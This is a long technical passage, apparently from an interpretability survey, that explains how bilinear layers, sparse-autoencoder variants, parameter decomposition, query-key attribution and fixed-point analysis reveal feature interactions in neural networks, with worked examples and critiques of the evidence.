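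Pictures that look interpretable can mislead, so a task with a known answer is a better test. In one such task, the correct label is "true" if an image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The weights of a bilinear network trained on this task had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the similarity to the target picture. Because the layer squares this similarity, strong matches with the picture and with its negative have the same effect. However, the task suits the method unusually well because its rule is close to a single squared term. The task came from a public interpretability challenge, and the method could not read the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

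Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct, without running the classifier, patterns that would fool it. Added to images, these patterns caused more errors than shuffled versions of them did. In a classifier trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors showed that it relied on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost always blank in the data, and patterns confined to those pixels also misled it. These results are causal evidence that the eigenvectors affect the classifier's predictions, at least in a network with one such layer.

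### Negation in a language model

In a language model, the output directions are less obvious. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories, then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers. They rewrote an MLP layer's weights in terms of the SAE features, so that each entry gives the effect of a pair of input features on an output feature.

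One output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone. So if the story is leading towards "bad", a "not" shifts the prediction towards "good". The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the pattern for a pure product. Activations predicted from only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual ones, and 0.76 for large activations.

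Masking words can't show whether an interaction is a product or a threshold, but this layer can only multiply, so here it must be a product. However, Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, and the evidence for it is a correlation between predicted and actual activations. Ablating the two kinds of input feature, separately and together, would show whether the words the model produces depend on the interaction as predicted from the weights.

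To see whether such simple structure is common, they approximated many output features with a few eigenvectors each, in this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was around 0.65 on tokens where the output feature was active. With two, most features had correlations above 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance, so even a successful approximation can miss much of the layer's behaviour.

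The result also depends on the SAE. In the largest model, the experimenters trained five SAEs on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last. The mean correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The model's weights were the same throughout. So when a feature seems to need many eigenvectors, the SAE may be undertrained, and this would be hard to detect from the reconstruction error.

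### Separating interactions during training

Products might also help a network to learn different interactions separately. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised case in which training moves a layer's interaction matrix directly towards a target matrix. They split both matrices into the same independent parts and show that the strength $c_i$ of each part follows

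$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)(c_i - s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the part's target strength and $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the layer's two weight matrices already represent it. No other part appears in the equation, so one could change the target for one part, for instance to zero in order to remove an ability, without disturbing the rest.

This proof assumes that the learned matrix already lines up with the target's parts. It also assumes that training compares the matrices directly, whereas ordinary training compares outputs on examples. If two inputs usually occur together in those examples, an error in one part can change the other. Nema and colleagues report that, on small algebraic problems such as addition modulo 97, networks with products recovered the underlying operations better than networks with pointwise activation functions. They deliberately chose problems with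 algebraic structure and don't propose bilinear layers as a general replacement.

### The cost, and models that already exist

Bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than the usual alternatives. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer language models of about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a widely used gated layer. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's loss in 6% fewer passes. With equal training time the difference almost disappeared (1.337 against 1.336), because the bilinear layer is faster to compute.

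The method does not apply directly to a model that already has another activation function, but a model with SwiGLU layers can be converted. SwiGLU's activation function is $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, which becomes linear at $\beta = 0$. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero while fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. After 400 million tokens, its loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy fine-tuned without the change. They tried only one schedule and expected longer training to narrow the gap.

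Even if its loss is similar, the converted model may work differently from the original, because fine-tuning may have replaced some of the original interactions with others. Its weights therefore explain the converted model, not necessarily the original. Comparing the second differences of the same features before and after conversion would test whether the interactions changed. The conversion also requires a layer that multiplies two factors. An ordinary ReLU or GELU layer has no second factor, so making its activation function linear would make the whole layer linear.

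### Product terms in an SAE's decoder

A researcher who can't change the model can still change the tool that describes it. *PolySAE* keeps an SAE's encoder, so each feature still corresponds to one direction in the activation, but adds products of two and three features to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2 B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3 \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z).$$

The vector $z$ holds the feature activations, and $z \otimes z$ contains all products of two of them. If $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE. In the motivating example, "Starbucks", an ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature or represent it as "star" plus "coffee", the same way it would represent a text about stars and coffee. PolySAE can add a direction that appears only when the "star" and "coffee" features are both active.

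The SAEs in the experiments have 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs. In GPT-2 small, a separate output direction for each pair would require about 100 billion parameters. PolySAE instead projects the features onto a much smaller set of shared coordinates, typically 64 for the product terms. It squares or cubes each coordinate and maps the results back to the activation space. Squaring a coordinate such as $z_1 + z_2$ gives $z_1^2 + 2z_1z_2 + z_2^2$, which contains the product of the two features but also their squares. A second coordinate can cancel the squares, since $(z_1+z_2)^2 - (z_1-z_2)^2 = 4z_1z_2$. For GPT-2 small, the extension adds about 3% to the SAE's parameters. However, pairs can't have independent strengths, because millions of them share the same 64 coordinates.

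The experiments compare PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three SAE types that differ in how they limit the number of active features. For each of six classification tasks, a simple classifier predicted the label from a single feature. The table gives its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 100 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the tasks and the three SAE types.

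| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 points. It is smallest in the largest model, although four models are too few to establish a trend. However, PolySAE's reconstruction error was slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in three. If products of features were a large part of what ordinary SAEs miss, a decoder with products should reconstruct the activations better.

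The higher scores could also come from PolySAE's changes to the linear part of the decoder, which passes through the shared coordinates and keeps them orthogonal. In the main ablation, the orthogonality constraint alone raised F1 by 2.9 points. But every version in that ablation had product terms, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is due to them. Training the same decoder with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ fixed at zero would show this.

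### Co-occurrence and steering

The decoder might only learn which features often appear together. To check this in GPT-2 small, the PolySAE researchers compared the strength of each pair's product term, computed from the decoder's weights, with how often both features were active in a million texts. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count.

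The low correlation shows that the product strengths don't simply copy co-occurrence. The contrast with 0.82 is less informative, because covariance measures how features vary together in the data, while the product strengths come from the weights alone. Random weights would also give a correlation near zero, so the result leaves open whether the product terms represent meaningful combinations.

Ratings of the feature pairs themselves give more direct evidence. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 pairs with non-negligible product terms on how well the combination matched the concept one would expect from the two features, and 8,550 of them (12%) scored above 0.9. Rating randomly chosen pairs that are active together would show how many high scores GPT-4o mini gives when there is no product term.

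The researchers also tested whether the features could steer GPT-2 small. They chose 27 pairs of features, each with a target word, and wrote 12 prompts for each pair. For "Canada" and "oil", the target was the Keystone pipeline. Adding both features' directions to the residual stream improved the target word's rank in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in three. Averaged over prompts, PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 pairs.

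But the experimenters added only the sum of the two ordinary directions, $d_i + d_j$, and left out the product term, which is supposed to represent the combination. The test therefore suggests that training with product terms leads to more useful linear features, at least for combinations taken from PolySAE's own examples. It doesn't show that the product directions influence the model. A direct test would add the product direction alone and compare its effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

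### Describing an activation and explaining it

Even a perfect decoder with product terms would not show how the network computed the activation. Suppose that an activation vector always equals $z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + z_1z_2d_3$, where each feature is 0 or 1. An earlier bilinear layer could have multiplied the two features to produce the component along $d_3$, or a ReLU neuron could have computed their AND. The network could also have looked up the whole word "Starbucks" in its embedding, in which case the "star" and "coffee" features played no part in producing that component. The activations are the same in all three cases, so the same decoder fits them.

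The decoder also doesn't show what later layers do with the extra component. An ordinary SAE with a third feature for $d_3$ would describe these activations equally well, and as the crosscoder penalty showed, such a feature can easily hide an interaction. A product term is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. If an earlier layer combined the features, removing the "star" feature before that layer should also remove the $d_3$ component. If removing $d_3$ alone then changes the output, the model uses the combination.

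### Autoencoders for curved structure

PolySAE multiplies features it has already found, whereas bilinear autoencoders build the products into each feature. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) define each feature's activation as a quadratic form, $z_i = x^\top W_i x$, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct the products of all pairs of entries in the activation vector, rather than the vector itself.

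This suits concepts that a model spreads over a curved shape. Suppose a model stores the twelve months as points on a circle in a plane with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. An ordinary SAE would need several directions, each covering part of the circle. The single quadratic feature $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the same value for every month, and its two eigenvectors span the plane. Identifying a particular month also requires its position in that plane.

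Dooms and colleagues compared three versions. The simplest squares a single direction, another combines a few squared directions, and the most flexible allows any quadratic form up to a technical limit. On the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, more flexible versions had lower reconstruction error at every layer tested. Some improvement is expected, because each version includes the simpler ones as special cases.

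At layer 18, five dimensions were enough to capture most of the features restricted to combining a few directions, while the unrestricted features usually needed many more. The low dimension is therefore partly a result of the restriction, and Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that such structure emerged only when they required it. Some features are still informative. One arranges occurrences of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another has positive values for "for example" and "for instance" but negative values for other uses of "for".

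Individual features, however, are unstable. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, the features matched at 15 to 50%, while the subspace they spanned agreed at more than 90% for similar penalties. A claim about the subspace is therefore safer than a claim that the model contains a particular feature.

Squaring also discards the sign of the activation, which can merge two concepts stored in opposite directions. A more basic limitation for studying interactions is that products of activation entries show which entries rise and fall together, but not whether the network combines them. Dooms and colleagues leave ablation of their features to future work.

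### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition looks for interactions in the weights of a model without changing its architecture. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents. Each part reads one direction $V_c$ from the input and writes one direction $U_c$ to the output:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

A matrix can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for a sum in which only a few parts matter on any one token. They train a separate network to predict an importance between 0 and 1 for each part on each token. A part with importance 0 must be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant parts, without much change to the output. Further penalties keep the number of important parts small and discourage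 any one part from being important too often.

The requirement covers every combination of removals because single ablations would miss some mistakes. If two parts are redundant, removing either one is harmless but removing both isn't, so at least one must count as important. Two parts that cancel each other can be removed together but not separately, so both must count as important. There are far too many combinations to check them all, so training uses random ones and others chosen by an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals.

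Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 parts that were ever important in practice, of which about 205 were important on an average token. The reconstruction is good when all the parts are present and gets worse as they are removed:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
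| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with nonzero importance kept | 2.94 | 12% |

The model that keeps only the important parts performs about as well as the original did an eighth of the way through its training. The adversary can do much more damage, with the divergence from the original model's predictions reaching 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the result shows that the finished decomposition does not allow parts to be safely removed in every combination, even though it was trained toward that goal.

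When each was trained with its standard objective, the method lost less performance than transcoders for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same objective. In a separate series of runs, the method still used 6,500 to 7,000 parts when the number allowed was increased eightfold, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were given. This difference matters because a list of interactions is easier to trust if it doesn't grow with the size of the dictionary.

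### An interaction matrix for the parts

Parts of an MLP layer's first weight matrix can interact because they feed the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how much they overlap. Let $U_{ic}$ be the weight of part $c$ on neuron $i$, and let $m_{tc}$ be the part's activation on token $t$ multiplied by its importance there. The score is then, in essence,

$$I_{cc'} = \frac{\sum_i |U_{ic}||U_{ic'}|}{\sum_i U_{ic}^2} \times \frac{\sum_t |m_{tc}||m_{tc'}|}{\sum_t m_{tc}^2}.$$

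The first factor is large if the two parts have large weights on the same neurons, and the second is large if they are active on the same tokens. Suppose part $c$ has weights of 1 on two neurons and activations of 2 on two tokens, while part $c'$ has a weight of 1 on one of those neurons and an activation of 1 on one of those tokens. Then $I_{cc'} = \frac12 \times \frac14 = 0.125$, but the score in the other direction is $1 \times 2 = 2$. The smaller part hardly affects the input of the neurons that the larger part uses, but the larger part may considerably change the smaller part's effect.

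In the model's first layer, most scores between different parts were much smaller than 1, the score of a part with itself. Many of the large scores were between parts that a clustering method had already grouped together. Others involved a few parts that overlapped with nearly all the rest. If this pattern held generally, one could explain a layer using small groups of parts and a few widely shared ones, without considering every pair. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a pattern like this because unrelated computations would disturb each other if they interacted. But the second layer had many more large scores, which they take as a possible sign that the decomposition failed there.

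They call the measure crude, with good reason. Like the metric for crosscoder features, it uses only a neuron's inputs, so a high score doesn't prove an interaction. A low score is also weak evidence of independence, because averaging over tokens can hide a strong interaction between parts that are rarely active together. Since the parts can be removed separately, one could instead measure the second difference for the highest-scoring pairs and for a random sample of the others.

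### Which method to use

Bilinear layers are the most useful option for anyone free to choose the architecture, because the interactions within a layer can be read exactly from the weights. A weight-sparse transformer is another option, and it limits the number of connections instead of their form. For an existing model, the choice of method depends on the question, and each method has its own signs of failure.

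| Aim | Method | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Read a layer's exact interactions | Bilinear layer | Many eigenvalues of similar size; a few eigenvectors predict the output poorly |
| Find combinations of features in activations | PolySAE | Setting the product terms to zero costs little; random pairs look as meaningful as strong ones |
| Find circles, clusters or other shapes | Bilinear autoencoder | Another training run gives different features, or even a different subspace |
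| Describe an ordinary model through its weights | Parameter decomposition | Removing "unimportant" parts raises the loss; most parts of a layer overlap |

The two autoencoders are best for suggesting what to test, since neither uses the weights that produced the activation. Parameter decomposition is better for claims about mechanism in an ordinary network, but it requires much more training, and the published results for a whole language model are from a model with only four layers.

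## Explaining why an attention head attends where it does

In ordinary language models, the query-key product gives each pair of positions an attention score, and a researcher can read the interactions in this product exactly. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the product to explain why heads in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to one position and not another.

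Their method, QK attribution, starts from SAEs trained on the residual stream. An SAE writes the vectors at the destination $t$ and the source $s$ as sums of features, a constant bias $b$ and an error:

$$x_t = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + e_t, \qquad x_s = \sum_j y_j d_j + b + e_s.$$

With $W = W_Q^\top W_K$, multiplying out the score $x_t^\top W x_s$ gives

$$\sum_{i,j} z_i y_j\, d_i^\top W d_j + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^\top W (b + e_s) + \sum_j y_j\, (b + e_t)^\top W d_j + (b + e_t)^\top W (b + e_s).$$

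Each term in the first sum pairs one feature at the destination with one at the source, and is exactly their second difference in the score, as in a bilinear layer. The next two sums contain the effects of features on one side that don't depend on features on the other, and the last term contains no features. If the model normalises its residual stream, the expansion holds with the normalisation fixed at its value on the prompt.

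Suppose the destination has a "name" feature of strength 2 and an "aunt" feature of strength 1. The source "Sally" has a "first name" feature and a "name of an aunt" feature, each of strength 1, while the source "Peter" has only the "first name" feature, also of strength 1. The weight $d_i^\top W d_j$ is 1.5 between "name" and "first name" and 1 between "aunt" and "name of an aunt", and all other terms are zero. The last column adds "Polly", another aunt.

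| Source | Name pair | Aunt pair | Score | Attention | Attention with "Polly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 3 | 1 | 4 | 73% | 42% |
| "Peter" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 27% | 16% |
| "Polly" | 3 | 1 | 4 | absent | 42% |

### Competition between positions

The expansion explains attention scores, but because of the softmax, the attention on one position also depends on the scores of the others. For example, "Polly" reduces the attention on "Sally" from 73% to 42% without changing the score of "Sally".

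For the same reason, the largest term in a score can be irrelevant. The name pair contributes 3 of the 4 points for "Sally", but it also contributes 3 to "Peter", so it can't explain why "Sally" gets more attention than "Peter". Comparing two positions avoids this problem. The logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights equals the difference between their scores, which is still a sum over feature pairs. Here the difference is 1 and comes entirely from the aunt pair. The ratio stays at 2.7 to 1 when "Polly" appears. The name pair would matter in a comparison with a word that isn't a name.

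Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, apply a similar correction when they split scores by the component that wrote each part of the residual stream. They subtract each contribution's average over positions and measure the spread that remains. For "Sally" and "Peter" alone, subtracting the average leaves 0 for the name pair and ±0.5 for the aunt pair.

Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for such competitors in GPT-2 small. They trained SAEs on the outputs of individual heads and described each output feature by the source and destination features that activate it. One feature responds to "://" followed later by "com",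 as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature.

Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched such a pattern also contained a competitor, and the output feature was weaker on average in those examples. For heads in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also prepended one to four copies of a competing word, and the feature weakened as they added more. Prepending words moves the rest of the text to later positions, which prepending neutral words can control for. A list of the texts that activate a feature most strongly is unlikely to reveal a competitor, because competitors tend to be missing from those texts.

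Because positions compete for attention, a head can also count how often a word appears. If a head gives the same score to a word and to the token that starts the text, and ignores everything else, one copy of the word gets 50% of the attention, two copies together get 67%, and three get 75%. Examining any single pair of positions would not reveal this counting. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer whose activation tends to rise with the number of times "games" appears.

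### Finding the heads that matter

A large model has many heads, so one first needs to know which of them carried the information under study. Kamath and colleagues begin with an attribution graph, which treats the attention weights as constants, and split each connection between two features by head. The share of head $h$, called its head loading, is

$$a_s a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\right) A_h(t,s).$$

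Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices the head reads and writes through, and $A_h(t,s)$ is its attention weight. The loading shows which heads moved the feature, and QK attribution then explains why those heads attended where they did.

This calculation is difficult in a graph of transcoder features, because a connection across several layers can pass through many chains of heads. At each layer, a path can go through any of 12 heads or bypass them all, so five layers allow $13^5$, or about 370,000, paths. SAEs on the residual stream at every layer avoid this problem by breaking each connection into steps of one layer. Kamath and colleagues also tried SAEs on the attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, but these accumulated more error across layers, until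 error terms dominated the attributions.

The disadvantage of using residual-stream SAEs instead of transcoders is that attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear. These attributions rely on gradients, so they may hold only near the prompt under study.

### Cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". This is induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern the way it continued before. According to the attributions, one set of heads attends from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it because "first name" features on "Sally" interact with "title preceding a name" features on "Aunt". These heads add information to the "Sally" position that the previous word was "Aunt". Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores have two parts, one that favors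 any name and one that favors the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where the selected heads compute their attention. When they removed the features, the induction stopped and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The features therefore affect the prediction through attention, not only through the information the heads copy.

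Several pairs of features often contribute independently to where a head attends. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features at the destination interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at the source. Separately, "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two positions interact with each other. The cross terms between these pairs are weak, so the matrix of contributions has a rank of at least 2, meaning that it takes at least two products of a query direction and a key direction to reproduce it. The query-side bias also interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads attend more to names whatever the destination contains.

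In the antonym case, the model completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". A few heads connect "small" features to "large" features. Inhibiting the "opposite" features at the destination made the model predict French synonyms of "small", such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features at the source had a similar but weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a model trained further to use few attention connections, in which the heads' output matrices turn "large" into "small".

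Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Heads attended to B because "correct answer" features on its tokens interacted with the query-side bias, and more strongly with features indicating that a multiple-choice answer was due. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and injecting them into A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism. They couldn't fully determine how the model computes those features, because error terms hid the relevant inputs. The attributions therefore explain how the model selects the option it has marked as correct, but not how it recognises that 1945 is correct.

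Another case concerns how a model judges whether a banana is yellow. The "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention score in one set of heads, the concordance heads, and lower it in another, the discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reverses these effects. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the query input of these heads moved their attention as predicted and changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The same heads also appear to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. In the banana case, the attributions gave no clear evidence that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the stated colour.

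### Finding query and key subspaces

QK attribution can only be as good as its SAE features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid SAEs by comparing keys that match a query in a chosen property with keys that don't, while keeping other properties the same. With $q$ and $k$ as the head's query and key vectors, they compute

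$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

Suppose queries and keys have two independent entries, each −1 or 1, and the property is the first entry. The average product is $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ for matching keys and $\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ for non-matching keys, so $\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. The second entry does not contribute to $\Delta C$. The diagonal sums to 2, the average difference in score between matching and non-matching keys.

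For larger matrices, a singular value decomposition splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of one query direction and one key direction, ordered by strength. The rank is the number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$. In small attention heads trained on synthetic data, the method recovered the true ranks when the head had enough dimensions to store the two properties separately. With too few dimensions, the head stored them in superposition and the method failed.

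Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, had rank 1, so together they gave a five-dimensional subspace. Swapping two items' coordinates in this subspace moved attention from one item to the other much more effectively than swapping them in a random subspace of the same size. The swap didn't move all the attention, so other features must also contribute.

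In a second task, the prompt listed objects and the boxes that contain them, and the model had to identify which box held a given object. The subspace for an object's place in the list usually had rank 2 or 3, and the subspace for its identity had rank 9 or 10. Changing either one moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. The two subspaces did not fully explain the attention scores.

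A property can have rank 9 or 10, which is a reason to doubt explanations that list one pair of directions at a time. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rebuild heads' attention patterns from a sparse set of such pairs, but couldn't match the patterns closely in preliminary experiments. Contrastive covariance handles larger subspaces, but the researcher has to choose the property in advance, so it won't find a feature that nobody thought to look for.

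### Tracing signals from head to head

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, need neither SAEs nor chosen properties. Their method, ACC++, finds what earlier components wrote into the residual stream to make a head attend where it did:

1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends. Split the head's matrix $W$ by singular value decomposition into pairs of one query direction and one key direction. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) supports this choice of directions.
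2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads, MLP layers and the embedding. The part of one output that lies along one direction is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, using Integrated Gradients. Remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote the removed signals.

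Because the ranking uses the final weight, it accounts for competing positions. An earlier version used a linear approximation of the softmax and chose components and directions separately. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ACC++ needed an average of 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for the earlier version.

Removing the signals stops the attention, but this isn't independent evidence, because the procedure continues until the attention stops. Ablations on IOI provide better evidence, since removing subsets of the signals often changed the model's performance measurably while barely changing the residual stream.

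Franco and colleagues also had one language model describe each signal from texts that activate it, and a second model test whether the description fitted such texts better than random ones. The fit was statistically significant for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to do better than chance to pass this test, so passing doesn't show that it is complete. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

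The traces show that a head can do the same job using different signals. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the correct name in the IOI task. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 9 attends to her name because of that mark. When the correct name comes first in the pair, this mark would be on the wrong name, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A graph that records only which heads take part would not show this difference.

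### Position encodings and compensating heads

Many models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The weight of a feature pair then depends on the distance between the two tokens. In a single plane of the rotation, a pair that contributes 2 when the relative rotation is zero contributes 0 at 90 degrees and −2 at 180 degrees. Franco and colleagues include the rotation in the token vectors, which gives the correct score with one matrix per head. However, a single weight can't describe the pair at every distance. Kamath and colleagues leave position for future work, although it probably matters even for induction. For example, if a text names several aunts, the heads should attend to the latest one.

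Heads can also compensate for one another. In the "Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the others, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They attribute this to later heads, which may start attending to a position when an earlier head stops. Changing one head may therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on that head. Measuring the effect both with and without the other heads' patterns frozen separates the head's direct influence from the compensation.

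A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for attention in which each feature could use a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention weight matrices of their four-layer model into parts and found that these parts typically span several heads. One query part, which is active on some forms of "to be", interacts with just two key parts. With one of them, it detects "it" followed by one of those forms.

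### Heads that do different things on different texts

An explanation from one prompt may describe only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a head's attention across ordinary text. They found that a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku already known to help measure line width also connects the pieces of long words and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". Based on attributions for individual years, the head seemed to treat all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

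The strongest examples in ordinary text for the head that selects multiple-choice answers included no multiple-choice questions. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the head attended to whatever content the model had marked as relevant to what it was about to write. Different features marked this content in different texts, but the head's key matrix mapped many of these features to similar directions. The researchers think this is one general behaviour, though they haven't surveyed the head systematically.

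Another head seemed to attend between places at random until Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as belonging to a country when one of them didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This pattern of attending to mismatched places also helped explain a puzzling example, in which "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. But many of the head's examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern, and some don't involve places.

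## Finding the fixed points of a recurrent network

A transformer can attend to any earlier word, but a recurrent neural network (RNN) has to carry everything it needs from earlier words in a single vector, its state. It takes in one input at a time and applies the same update at every step,

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $h$ is the state and $x$ the input. Two inputs interact when the first changes what the second does to the state. Because $F$ never changes, the network is a dynamical system, and one can often explain it by how the update behaves near a few special states.

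David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a way to find these states in *Opening the Black Box* (2013):

1. Hold the input at a constant value $x^*$, usually zero.
2. Search for states that the update leaves almost unchanged, by minimising $q(h) = \lVert h - F(h, x^*)\rVert^2$. Start the search from many states that the network visits on real inputs.
3. At each state found, compute two Jacobians of the update, $J_{rec}$ with respect to the state and $J_{inp}$ with respect to the input. Near a fixed point $h^*$, the deviation $\Delta h = h - h^*$ then approximately follows a linear rule, $\Delta h_t \approx J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}(x_t - x^*)$.
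4. Compute the eigenvalues of $J_{rec}$. Each step multiplies a small deviation along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the deviation dies out if the eigenvalue's size is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

### A one-bit memory

The state of the network $h_{t+1} = \tanh(1.5\,h_t)$ is a single number. The function tanh is roughly a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Solving $h = \tanh(1.5h)$ gives three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.86. Because the state is one-dimensional, the Jacobian is the slope, which at a fixed point equals $1.5(1-h^2)$. This is 1.5 at zero and 0.39 at the other two, so zero is unstable and the other two are stable. A state of 0.1 grows to 0.15, then 0.22, and approaches 0.86, while −0.1 approaches −0.86, so the network preserves one bit of information, the sign of its starting state.

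Now add inputs, so that $h_{t+1} = \tanh(1.5\,h_t + x_t)$, and start at 0.86.

| First input | Second input | State after one step | After two steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.28 | −0.52 | −0.86 |

Neither input alone has a lasting effect, but together they flip the memory, an interaction of about −1.72. The linear rule at 0.86 is additive, so it can't produce this interaction. It occurs because the network has a second stable state, and it takes both inputs to push the network past zero, the boundary between the two states.

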